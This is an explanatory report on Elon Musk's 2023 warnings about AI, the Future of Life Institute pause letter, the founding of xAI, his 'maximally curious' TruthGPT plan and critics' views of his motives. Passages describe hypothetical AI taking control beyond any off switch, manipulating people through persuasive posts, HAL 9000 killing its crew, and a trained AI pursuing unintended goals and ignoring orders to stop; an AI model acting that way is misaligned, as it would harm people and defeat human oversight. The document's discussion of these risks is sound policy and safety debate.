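# Elon Musk's public statements on AI danger in spring 2023

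## What Musk said and did between February and July 2023

Elon Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he also owned the social network Twitter. Between February and July of that year, he warned that artificial intelligence could destroy civilization, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months, and founded a company to compete with OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. The warnings and the letter were public immediately, but news of the company came out weeks after he founded it, so people learned of these events in a different order from the one in which they happened.

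### Musk and OpenAI before 2023

Musk worried about AI long before ChatGPT. He had called the technology "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in April 2023 he wrote that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to urge AI regulation. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) noted that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. A month earlier, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk had decided to give $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit, for research on making AI safe. FLI wrote the pause letter eight years later.

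Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit research laboratory in December 2015 and co-chaired its board. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, described him as its biggest initial donor. Accounts of the money differ. According to VentureBeat, Musk and other backers together pledged up to $1 billion. NBC Connecticut, in a story from the business channel CNBC, repeated an earlier report by the news site Semafor that Musk alone had committed $1 billion over several years and then backed out. In May 2023, Musk estimated that he had given "on the order of $50 million" but said he was not sure of the exact number.

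Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would remove a possible conflict of interest, as Tesla was doing more and more AI work of its own. A year later Musk added that Tesla was competing with OpenAI for some of the same people, that he had engineering problems at Tesla to attend to, and that he disagreed with some of what the OpenAI team wanted to do. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023), an Associated Press story, reports both explanations. According to Mollman, the Wall Street Journal later described a power struggle with Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, over control and direction.

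In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. By 2020 Musk was tweeting that OpenAI "should be more open" and that he had no control over it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, he at first admired it, telling Altman it was "scary good". On 16 December he wrote that training AI "to be woke", which he equated with training it to lie, was "deadly".

### Complaints, recruiting and a company in Nevada

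Microsoft put several billion dollars more into OpenAI in January 2023. On 17 February Musk complained on Twitter that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source non-profit and a counterweight to Google, and that it was now a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Fortune (2023) pointed out that a non-profit still legally governed OpenAI's commercial business.

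On 27 February, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Musk had spent recent weeks approaching AI researchers about a new laboratory to build an alternative to ChatGPT. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had been briefed on the conversations. Musk was trying to recruit Igor Babuschkin to lead the work. Babuschkin specialised in the kind of model behind chatbots and had just left Google's sister company DeepMind. The reporters inferred from Musk's complaints about "woke" AI that the new chatbot would have fewer restrictions on divisive subjects, but Babuschkin told them that this was not Musk's objective. Fortune (2023) noted the next day that Musk had not confirmed any specifics.

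The recruiting was therefore public knowledge a month before the pause letter appeared, though only through unnamed sources and one interview. In March, Musk also told Tesla investors that some kind of regulatory authority should oversee AI development and make sure that it was "operating in the public interest".

X.AI Corp. was incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023, but nobody reported it that month. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's online business register, has two entries for the company, both from that day. They are the articles of incorporation of a for-profit corporation and the initial list, the form on which a new Nevada company names its officers. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that Musk was the sole director and Jared Birchall the secretary, and that the company had authorised the sale of 100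 million shares. Birchall runs Musk's family office, which manages his private wealth.

OpenAI released GPT-4, the model that FLI would use as its threshold, days after the filing. Relations between Musk and OpenAI's leadership were poor by then. On 23 March Altman called Musk a "jerk" in an interview, though he acknowledged that Musk cared about the future of humanity. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'*, covered the remark alongside a new report that ChatGPT's success had made Musk "furious".

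### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* 22 March 2023, and the press reported it widely from 29 March. The letter's central request was that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly.

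FLI argued that laboratories were in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, whether all jobs should be automated, including the fulfilling ones, whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. FLI wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

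Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance, so that any system following the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted faster work on government policy, including new regulators for AI, tracking of very large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. Ordinary AI research could continue, as could the use and refinement of systems already on the market.

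FLI's open letter did not say how to measure a model's power or, as Kahn observed, how anyone would verify a pause. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work FLI had cited in support, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. On 31 March, FLI replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the total amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. It did not name the threshold.

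More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March and more than 1,800 by 31 March; FLI's page now has 31,810 signatures. Besides Musk the early names included:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize
- Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple
- Yuval Noah Harari, the author of *Sapiens*
- Gary Marcus, a writer on AI and a frequent critic of the industry
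- Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who both ran AI companies themselves

Musk was thus not the only signatory with a stake in an AI business, though the public did not yet know that his had already been formed as a company. At least four Google employees appeared on the list, three of them from DeepMind. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* that no OpenAI employee had signed by 28 March. Altman's name appeared briefly and then disappeared, and TIME, Perrigo's magazine, could not verify that every signature was genuine. FLI said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended and that people had maliciously added false names. It said it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. Nobody disputed Musk's signature in the coverage of those weeks.

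Musk did not write the letter. FLI says its staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and that the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, also said that Musk had no part in the drafting.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when the news broke. A spokesperson for Anthropic, a rival laboratory founded by former OpenAI researchers, welcomed the debate without endorsing the pause. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who runs an AI company, called the pause "a terrible idea" and saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement.

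### Musk's money and FLI

Musk had a financial tie to FLI, but early coverage overstated it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March, at first described the Musk Foundation, his charity, as FLI's primary donor. Reuters then corrected the story to say that the foundation is "a major, not the primary donor".

The known sums support the correction. After the $10 million in 2015, FLI received $4 million from Musk's foundation in 2021. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reports the later gift from the foundation's tax filing. It was about 2.5 per cent of the roughly $160 million that the foundation gave away that year. Musk was also an adviser to FLI, as was the actor Morgan Freeman. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names the programmer Vitalik Buterin as FLI's largest donor "by far" and says his unconditional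 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. It also says that donors do not influence FLI's positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, the former Skype engineer who co-founded FLI and sits on its board.

### Which came first

According to the Nevada record, Musk incorporated X.AI Corp. on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the FLI letter. Some news coverage of the 2026 trial in Musk v. Altman, his lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, wrongly says he signed the letter shortly before incorporating xAI. He probably had not agreed to the same text before the filing either, since FLI built its request around GPT-4 and cited OpenAI's technical report on the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4 only after the filing.

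A newspaper reader on 29 March could know that Musk had funded FLI, was angry with OpenAI, and was reportedly hiring for a competitor. The competitor already legally existed and was listed in a state register, but reporters first wrote about the entry on 14 April, more than two weeks after the letter made headlines.

### April: chips, the filing and the Carlson interview

The first sign of spending came in the second week of April, when Business Insider reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) for an AI project at Twitter. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation in training a large model. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars and noted that it was unclear from the reports whether Musk or Twitter had bought them. The project involved a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT.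 Business Insider's sources did not know the project's final purpose but suggested it might improve Twitter's search or advertising, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk buys thousands of GPUs for Twitter A.I. project*. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* reported that Twitter had also hired two former DeepMind researchers more than a month earlier.

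Musk confirmed part of this in a live audio interview with the BBC that week. "It seems like everyone and their dog is buying GPUs at this point," he said, and added that Twitter and Tesla were "certainly" among the buyers. He did not mention X.AI in that answer.

Two newspapers revealed the company on Friday 14 April. The Wall Street Journal reported the Nevada filing. The Financial Times reported that Musk was assembling a team of researchers and engineers for a start-up to rival OpenAI, was talking to several investors, and had secured thousands of Nvidia GPUs. These may be some or all of the chips that Business Insider had reported were at Twitter. "It's real and they are excited about it," a source told the Financial Times. According to the Journal's report, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk starts possible OpenAI competitor*, Musk had recruited a scientist from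 DeepMind but had had little success with OpenAI's staff. He did not respond to the Journal's request for comment.

Musk kept warning about AI over the following weekend, agreeing with a software developer who had written that it would hit people "like an asteroid". That week he had also welcomed the news that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was laying the groundwork for AI regulation.

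On 13 April, the day before the newspaper reports, Musk had recorded an interview with Tucker Carlson of Fox News, which Fox broadcast in two parts on 17 and 18 April. In it he said that AI had "the potential of civilization destruction", called for regulation, and announced that he would build an alternative to ChatGPT under the working name TruthGPT. This was his first detailed public statement that he meant to make a rival system, and it aired nearly four weeks after the date on the pause letter and more than five weeks after the incorporation.

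### May to July: regrets, an unsigned statement and the launch

Musk discussed his history with OpenAI again on 16 May, in an interview with David Faber of CNBC (2023) at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. "I am the reason OpenAI exists," he said. He claimed to have come up with the name and to have been instrumental in recruiting key scientists and engineers. When Faber asked whether he ought to have a larger stake in the company after investing so much, he replied, "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here." According to Fortune (2023), he explained that he had underestimated how profitable OpenAI could become. He also repeated his February charge that Microsoft exerted control over OpenAI. NECN reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, strongly denied it.

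On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a second public warning about AI, without Musk's signature. The one-sentence statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman among the signatories, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. TNW's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023) called Musk "a notable absentee". His absence need not have meant disagreement, as Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Reuters, in a story that Thai PBS World carried, that he had invited Musk and hoped he would sign within the week. Neither report makes clear whether Musk later signed.

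On 16 June, at the VivaTech technology conference in Paris, Musk said of the pause letter, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause." He had wanted to state "for the record" that he thought there should be one. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, also reported others' doubts. Hinton had told the US broadcaster NPR that if the research did not happen in the United States, it would simply happen in China. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw a collective action problem, in which no company gains by stopping alone, and guessed that FLI had probably meant to start a conversation. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called the request "not plausibly implementable".

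Musk had low expectations but did not soften his warnings. Three months after X.AI Corp. was founded, he told the Paris audience that AI would for the first time produce something "way smarter than the smartest human", that carelessness could cause a catastrophe, and that the technology needed strong regulation. He also said that a good outcome was most likely.

He publicly introduced the company in July as xAI. Its aim, according to McBride and Metz (2023) in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, was to "understand the universe", close to the wording he had used for TruthGPT in April. *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) listed the competitors Microsoft and Google among the staff's former employers and described the company's goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. Hendrycks, who had been hoping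 for Musk's signature about six weeks earlier, was xAI's safety adviser. In 2021, while still a doctoral student, Hendrycks had predicted on an online forum that Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023, but TIME remarked that he had not foreseen having a role in it himself.

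## Musk's argument about the danger and his proposed remedy

Musk made his case to a mass audience in his April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson. He explained his reasoning more fully at two live audio events on Twitter that July and defended it under direct questioning in 2026.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

Musk told Carlson that AI was more dangerous than mismanaged aircraft design or bad car production. He said that AI could destroy civilization, "however small one may regard that probability", and called the probability "non-trivial", though he did not say that disaster was likely (Duffy and Maruf, *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*).

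The argument rests on expected loss, which is the chance of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. Musk gave Carlson no probability, but if, for illustration, AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. An airliner that is certain to crash kills a few hundred. Even if the chance for AI were a thousand times smaller, the expected loss would be 80,000 lives. Musk could therefore grant that the probability might be small and still rank AI as a greater danger than aircraft and cars.

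Musk also thought more was at stake than the lives of people now living. At the xAI launch event on 14 July, according to the transcript on Readwise, he said he had never seen any evidence of aliens, which made him worry about how fragile civilization is. He thought it wise to assume that consciousness is extremely rare. If so, the end of humanity might leave this part of the galaxy with no conscious life.

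Multiplication shows how much a given probability matters, but it cannot supply the probability. Musk relied for that on a comparison with chimpanzees, reported in a Fox News story carried by the Observer-Reporter. He argued that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than humans, but humans are smarter, and AI would beat humans at what they do best. He said it was very hard to predict what would happen then, and likened it to a black hole. This argument is a good reason not to put the risk at zero, but it helps much less in choosing a figure. Someone could accept all of it and still put the chance far below 1 per cent.

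Musk was more hopeful about AI than the headlines about him suggested. In May he told CNBC that there was a strong probability of "an age of abundance" and some chance, which he hoped was small, that AI would destroy humanity. On 12 July he discussed AI with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reported that he expected "digital superintelligence", which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, within five or six years, and that he repeated the hopeful view he had given in Paris.

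Carlson asked Musk whether AI could take control, reach a point where nobody could turn it off, and make decisions for people. Musk replied, "Yeah, absolutely" (Hutchison, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control of Civilization*). In the second part of the interview, as summarised by Fox News, he suggested that the government should be able to cut the power to data centres. If administrators' passwords stopped working and software commands failed, there should be "some kind of hardware off switch". He admitted that he had no precise answer. A power switch would work only if somebody recognised the danger in time and was willing to use it.

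Musk also worried that a superintelligent AI could write very persuasively, keep learning what convinces people, and use this to influence them on social media. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* quotes him asking, "How would we even know?" He expected AI to have a significant influence on elections too. He said people would use it as a tool, and if it became smart enough the question would be "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?" Campaigners need only a good text generator, not superintelligence, to use AI as a tool to influence elections, so this was the most immediate of his warnings and depended least on his forecasts. His practical remedy was Twitter's paid verification, which he already sold. He told CNBC it would force a manipulator who wanted a million convincing accounts to find a million phone numbers and credit cards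 and pay about $8 a month for each.

### Regulation before an accident

Governments often write safety rules after people have died. Musk thought that if they waited to regulate AI until after "something terrible has happened," it might be too late and the AI might already be in control. "That's definitely where things are headed," he added, according to National Review.

Musk drew on his own experience of being regulated. He told Carlson that cars have to meet a great many rules and that a rocket launch can need approval from half a dozen or more federal agencies. "It's not fun to be regulated," he said, but he wanted AI to be regulated in something like the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates flight. In July he said that regulators seldom tell Tesla or SpaceX how to make a product safer, but he thought regulation worked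 because engineers who must justify a design to an outsider think harder about it and improve it.

Musk's proposed agency would first study AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, and only then propose rules. At the launch event he added that if all or most of the parties agreed to a rule, it should take effect after companies had time to adapt. He also favoured an industry body modelled on the Motion Picture Association, but wanted a "referee" as well so that companies would not decide everything for themselves.

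This was a mild remedy for so grave a danger. A rule that needs the consent of most of the companies it binds is unlikely to stop them from doing something they badly want to do. The timetable also fits badly with Musk's claim that waiting could be fatal. According to NBC San Diego, he suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before moving to oversight, which would use up much of the five or six years he expected before superintelligence. There is a case for starting slowly, since aviation regulators learn a lot from crashes and an AI regulator acting before any disaster would have to learn in other ways. Musk said regulation should not "meaningfully slow down" the arrival of AGI, which he guessed would come around 2029, though he thought a delay of six or twelve months would be worthwhile if it made AGI safer.

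The most common objection Musk heard was that China would not regulate AI and would leap ahead. He answered that on a recent visit he had told senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence could replace the Communist Party in charge of the country. He believed they had understood and would regulate. Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, doubted that such fears would slow China's AI work and said Xi Jinping would use the technology to cement "totalitarian control". Musk wanted an international authority but conceded that enforcement would be difficult.

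### Larry Page and the counterweight to Google

Musk traced the founding of OpenAI to a quarrel with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He used to stay at Page's house, where they talked about AI late into the evening. Musk said he urged caution, while Page wanted "a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible", as Futurism quoted him. When Musk took humanity's side, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk told CNBC the remark was the final straw and accepted the label. He told Carlson that Page "got very upset with me about OpenAI" and that the two had not spoken in years, according to Business Insider.

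All this is Musk's version of private conversations, but the argument he drew from it is about power and does not depend on the exact words. He estimated that after Google bought DeepMind, it had about three quarters of the world's AI talent, along with vast amounts of money and computing power. Page's special voting shares let him control the company with the support of only one or two colleagues. Musk argued that if one firm led the field and the man in charge did not worry about safety, nobody else could correct the mistake. That was why he had wanted OpenAI to be open-source and non-profit.

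By 2023 Musk thought OpenAI had turned into what it was meant to counter, and he told Carlson that he had taken his "eye off the ball". To CNBC he compared OpenAI to a charity for saving the Amazon rainforest that becomes a lumber company and sells the trees. He also explained that he was suspicious of Microsoft because, as he understood the deal, it had rights to OpenAI's software and model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so it could run the systems itself and cut OpenAI off at any point.

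He also repeated to Carlson his December 2022 complaint about training AI to lie. He meant training it to comment on some things, stay silent on others, and not say "what the data actually demands". Musk presented this as a safety argument, though many critics heard political branding in it. He illustrated it with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, must bring the crew to a mysterious monolith while keeping the monolith secret from them, and so decides to deliver them dead.

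HAL is a better example of conflicting orders than of lying. Musk came close to saying this in July, when he drew the lesson that nobody should give an AI impossible objectives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, reads the story as one about a machine that does what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. A chatbot that declines to discuss a subject may be irritating or biased, but it is quite different from a machine that can reconcile its two orders only by killing people.

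### TruthGPT and the curiosity argument

Musk proposed TruthGPT as a remedy, an AI that "tries to understand the nature of the universe". He told Carlson that such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". Fox News ended the quotation there, but PYMNTS included his next words, "hopefully, they would think that".

Musk explained this more fully in July. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that he loves Mars, but that it is much less interesting than an Earth with humans on it. He preferred this approach to programming morality directly, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to program, and because a machine that has learned a moral code might reverse it. AI researchers call this reversal the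 Waluigi effect, after the video-game character who is the evil opposite of Luigi.

Musk did not set the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Developers can give an AI the aim of understanding the universe, and it will keep that aim as it grows more capable.
2. An AI with that aim would find humans interesting.
3. It would learn more by keeping humans than by putting their planet to some other use.
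4. Humans kept for their interest would live well.

Few critics dispute the second point. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the rest in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a few days after xAI's launch. He shared Musk's dislike of building one culture's morality into a machine and called understanding the universe an admirable goal, but he thought it could not be the whole plan.

An AI could find humans interesting without being kind to them. Alexander noted that scientists find fruit flies interesting, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might lose interest once it had learned what flourishing humans do. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that humans are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could exterminate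 chimpanzees but have chosen to set up protected zones instead. The example supports the idea that humans would survive, but people protect chimpanzees partly out of sympathy, which curiosity alone does not provide. Life in a protected zone would also fall far short of the age of abundance Musk had described to CNBC.

Mars is also too easy a comparison, because it is bare rock. An AI that wants to learn as much as possible would compare humans with the most interesting thing it could make from the same matter and energy. Alexander's candidates included sentient lizard-people, simulations of humans that need few resources, and a very large particle accelerator. Patel pressed this point too, and Musk's reply is his best defence of the plan. He argued that wiping out humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and would destroy everything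 the AI could have learned from watching humans develop. That is a fair answer to the fear that an AI would kill people for a trivial gain. It is weaker if the AI could scan people and keep the information, as Alexander imagined, or build robots that differ from one another, as Mowshowitz objected.

Even a perfect goal would be useless if developers couldn't give it to an AI. They train AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. Alexander imagined an AI that seems curious because it explores Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune, but has actually learned to maximise its knowledge of the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it would then know everything about what was left. An AI that had learned to value complexity might prefer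 random noise to people.

Every developer faces this difficulty. Alongside Musk's theory, Fortune (2023) reported an admission by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI that they had no solution for "steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". But Alexander thought Musk's goal made matters worse in one important respect. An AI trained to follow orders can be told to be curious and then told to stop if it starts dissecting people, whereas one trained from the outset to be curious has no reason to listen. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* similarly concluded that curiosity is about as hard to instil as human values and would not bring a good outcome even if instilled.

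Musk replied to Patel that he was talking about probabilities and that trying was better than not trying. He wanted engineers to build "debuggers" that could trace a mistake or a deception to its origin inside the model, and he praised the rival company Anthropic for its work on this. Such tools would help with any goal, so they are not a reason to choose curiosity over other goals.

It is unclear whether seeking the truth settles what an AI will value. Musk argued in July that physics has no opposite, so an AI that holds to reality cannot flip as a moral code can. That may be true of the AI's beliefs, but its aims are a separate question, because two people who agree on every fact about a bomb can disagree about whether to drop it. Patel gave the example of physicists who did excellent science for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Musk said that they were stuck in systems they could not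 escape, and that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had been put on death row for saying he did not want to make weapons. Patel answered that von Braun then helped the Nazis. If anything, the case weakens Musk's argument, since accurate physics did not stop the rockets from being used as weapons.

Alexander doubted that the Waluigi effect was real, noting that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and he had never seen it turn Nazi. If the effect were real, he added, a curious AI could also flip into one that preferred dull moon dust to people. Musk has since lengthened his list of values, naming truth, curiosity and a sense of beauty in an interview on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis. He also told Patel that he did not expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves, so he thinks the values have to be right because humans will have no way to overrule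 them.

### Asking for a pause and joining the race

Musk signed the pause letter at the request of his friend Max Tegmark, though he expected nothing to come of it. At the July event with Khanna and Gallagher, he said that he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". Two days later he said that AGI was going to happen and that one could "either be a spectator or a participant". He said that he had long been reluctant to work on it, but that a spectator could do little to influence the result.

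Musk could consistently want everyone to stop and still decline to be the only one who did. He also thought that several companies were safer than one, because "competition makes companies honest", and that xAI, as a private company, would avoid the stock market pressures on Google and Microsoft. Kyle Kosic, an xAI engineer who had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI, told the same audience that AI's biggest danger was monopoly by a couple of organisations. To oversee xAI, Musk suggested giving a vote on its future to any verified human who wanted one, perhaps for a $10 fee.

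The objection to launching xAI is that a new entrant speeds up the race by competing for the same chips and researchers and giving every rival another reason to release early. One xAI team member said at the launch that the company wanted to "get things out of the door quickly" and hoped for a first release within weeks. OpenAI is an uncomfortable precedent. Musk founded it to make AI safer, but by his own account it moved the world from one dominant developer to two and then became "voracious for profit". He saw the irony and said he hoped xAI would not turn out "even worse". A contributor to the forum thread *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI Safety?* expected people to see some mild benefit at first, but thought the harms would outweigh it within a couple of years. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who rejects the choice between spectator and participant and wants people to campaign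 for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

OpenAI and Google were already competing hard, so a third company probably accelerated AI development less than the second had. But by Musk's own reasoning, even a slight increase in risk from xAI would matter, because a disaster could mean the loss of civilization. To justify the company on safety grounds, he needed it to be safer than its rivals by enough to offset any acceleration. In July 2023, the main reason he gave for believing it would be was the curiosity argument.

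## How critics read his motives

Many people thought Musk's argument did not explain his behaviour. Some said he wanted rivals to stop while he caught up. Others attributed his warnings to resentment at losing OpenAI, or to his campaign against "woke" AI. A group of AI researchers objected mainly to the pause letter, which they thought inflated imaginary dangers. A few commentators said Musk was a poor advocate for safety given what his own companies were doing.

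### Time to catch up

Soon after the letter appeared, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis discussed its proposed halt on training models stronger than GPT-4 in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. He believed GPT-4 was the most powerful model, so he argued that the halt would mainly hold back OpenAI and give other companies time to improve their own products. He noted that many of those companies employed people who had signed the letter.

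Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, made a similar charge on CNBC. He thought many parts of the letter were well-intentioned, but took some of it to mean "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up", according to TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*. At the Milken Institute's conference that spring, he criticized Musk by name. Teslarati quoted him saying Musk, "while signing that letter", was "trying to hire a whole team".

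The bluntest criticism came from the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla in early May. "Elon is behind," he told Bloomberg, in a story that Stars and Stripes (2023) carried. He said he "80% suspect[ed]" that the call to slow down "was so he could catch up", because Musk had realised how much AI mattered to Tesla's cars and to robotics. That part of his theory is weak, since a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would have done little to slow other car makers, but the theory fits X.AI much better.

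Both men had interests of their own. Hoffman was a former OpenAI board member and a co-founder of Inflection AI, another AI company (Sternlicht, 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*). Khosla's firm invested early in OpenAI. He put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that the investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years. He also believed that the United States was in a race with China that it had to win, so he would have opposed a pause no matter who had signed the letter.

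Evidence beyond their word also supports the case. Musk was recruiting in February and had incorporated X.AI Corp. by 9 March, and the pause would barely have restricted him. His company had no model yet and could have trained one up to the level of GPT-4 without breaking the pause, while OpenAI would have had to wait before training a successor.

OpenAI (2025) stated this reading most fully in the counterclaims it filed against Musk and xAI in Musk v. Altman on 9 April. It alleged that Musk "quietly created" xAI in March 2023 and, days later, "noisily supported" a moratorium that would have stalled OpenAI while others, above all Musk, caught up. A few weeks after that, according to OpenAI, his personal lawyer demanded confidential company documents, presenting Musk as a former donor worried that Microsoft might be taking advantage of OpenAI. When OpenAI tried to restrict how he could use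 the documents, the lawyer allegedly said it would "regret this conversation". Musk got access, and two weeks later he criticised OpenAI on national television.

OpenAI competes with xAI and is a party to the lawsuit, and its lawyers wrote this account to win the case. They claimed direct knowledge only of OpenAI and its own acts. They alleged everything else, including what Musk intended, "upon information and belief". The jury in the spring 2026 trial did not weigh the counterclaims, because the judge had brought forward only three of Musk's claims, as Local News Matters explained.

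The dates in OpenAI's account of March are right, but Musk's company did not stay secret for as long as OpenAI's lawyers implied. They wrote that Musk sought the documents without disclosing that he was building a competitor "in secret". If he got them in early May, two weeks before the CNBC interview of 16 May, two newspapers had already revealed the company's existence and he had announced TruthGPT on Fox News.

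Max Tegmark had already rejected the idea that Musk was trying to slow the competition in March 2023. "It's quite hilarious," he told Reuters. "This is not about one company." He pointed out that Musk had not helped to draft the letter, which is a good answer to the claim that Musk designed the pause but does not show why he signed it. The Future of Life Institute also addressed the worry that other countries would gain from a pause, saying that six months was not long enough for them to catch up.

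xAI's first model supports FLI on this. Grok reached a group of testers in November 2023, more than seven months after the letter, and by xAI's own account it fell somewhere between GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, as Pixel Envy's *Grok This* noted. A six-month pause would have ended with Musk still behind. It would also have left him less far behind, though, and a competitor does not need to draw level to benefit from a delay.

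Musk's best defence is his remark in June that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause. If that is true, he could not have been planning to profit from it. He said this only after the pause had failed, when it was convenient. But Tegmark, who organised the letter, later told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies either, because competition was too intense for any of them to pause alone. Tegmark still counted the letter a success because it had made worrying about AI respectable. If he saw it mainly as a way to change public opinion, Musk could well have done so too, though he might still have hoped that it would make OpenAI look reckless.

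The catch-up theory also doesn't explain Musk's earlier warnings. Business Insider's *Elon Musk's call to slow AI development is likely a ploy* (2023) presented Khosla's accusation alongside the reported purchase of 10,000 GPUs. It also noted Musk's 2016 remark that humans could become "house cats" to AI. He was not behind anyone in a chatbot race then, but he suggested a brain implant as the remedy, and his company Neuralink set out to make one.

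### Losing OpenAI

Hoffman's second explanation was that Musk thinks "It's only great if I do it". This fits the account of Musk's break with OpenAI in Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), published five days before the letter made headlines. Eight people familiar with the events said that in early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and offered to take control and run it himself. Altman and the other founders refused. Musk left, and his payments stopped, although OpenAI had announced that he would continue to fund it.

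OpenAI and Musk publicly attributed his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla. Semafor's reporter, Reed Albergotti, found some truth in this, as Tesla had already hired away Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's best researchers. But few people at OpenAI believed it was the real reason, and Musk's farewell speech, which dwelt on the conflict, was poorly received. Semafor's sources described him as furious after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. That December he cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data stream, which it used under a contract signed before he owned the company. Semafor treated his signature on the pause letter as a continuation of the feud.

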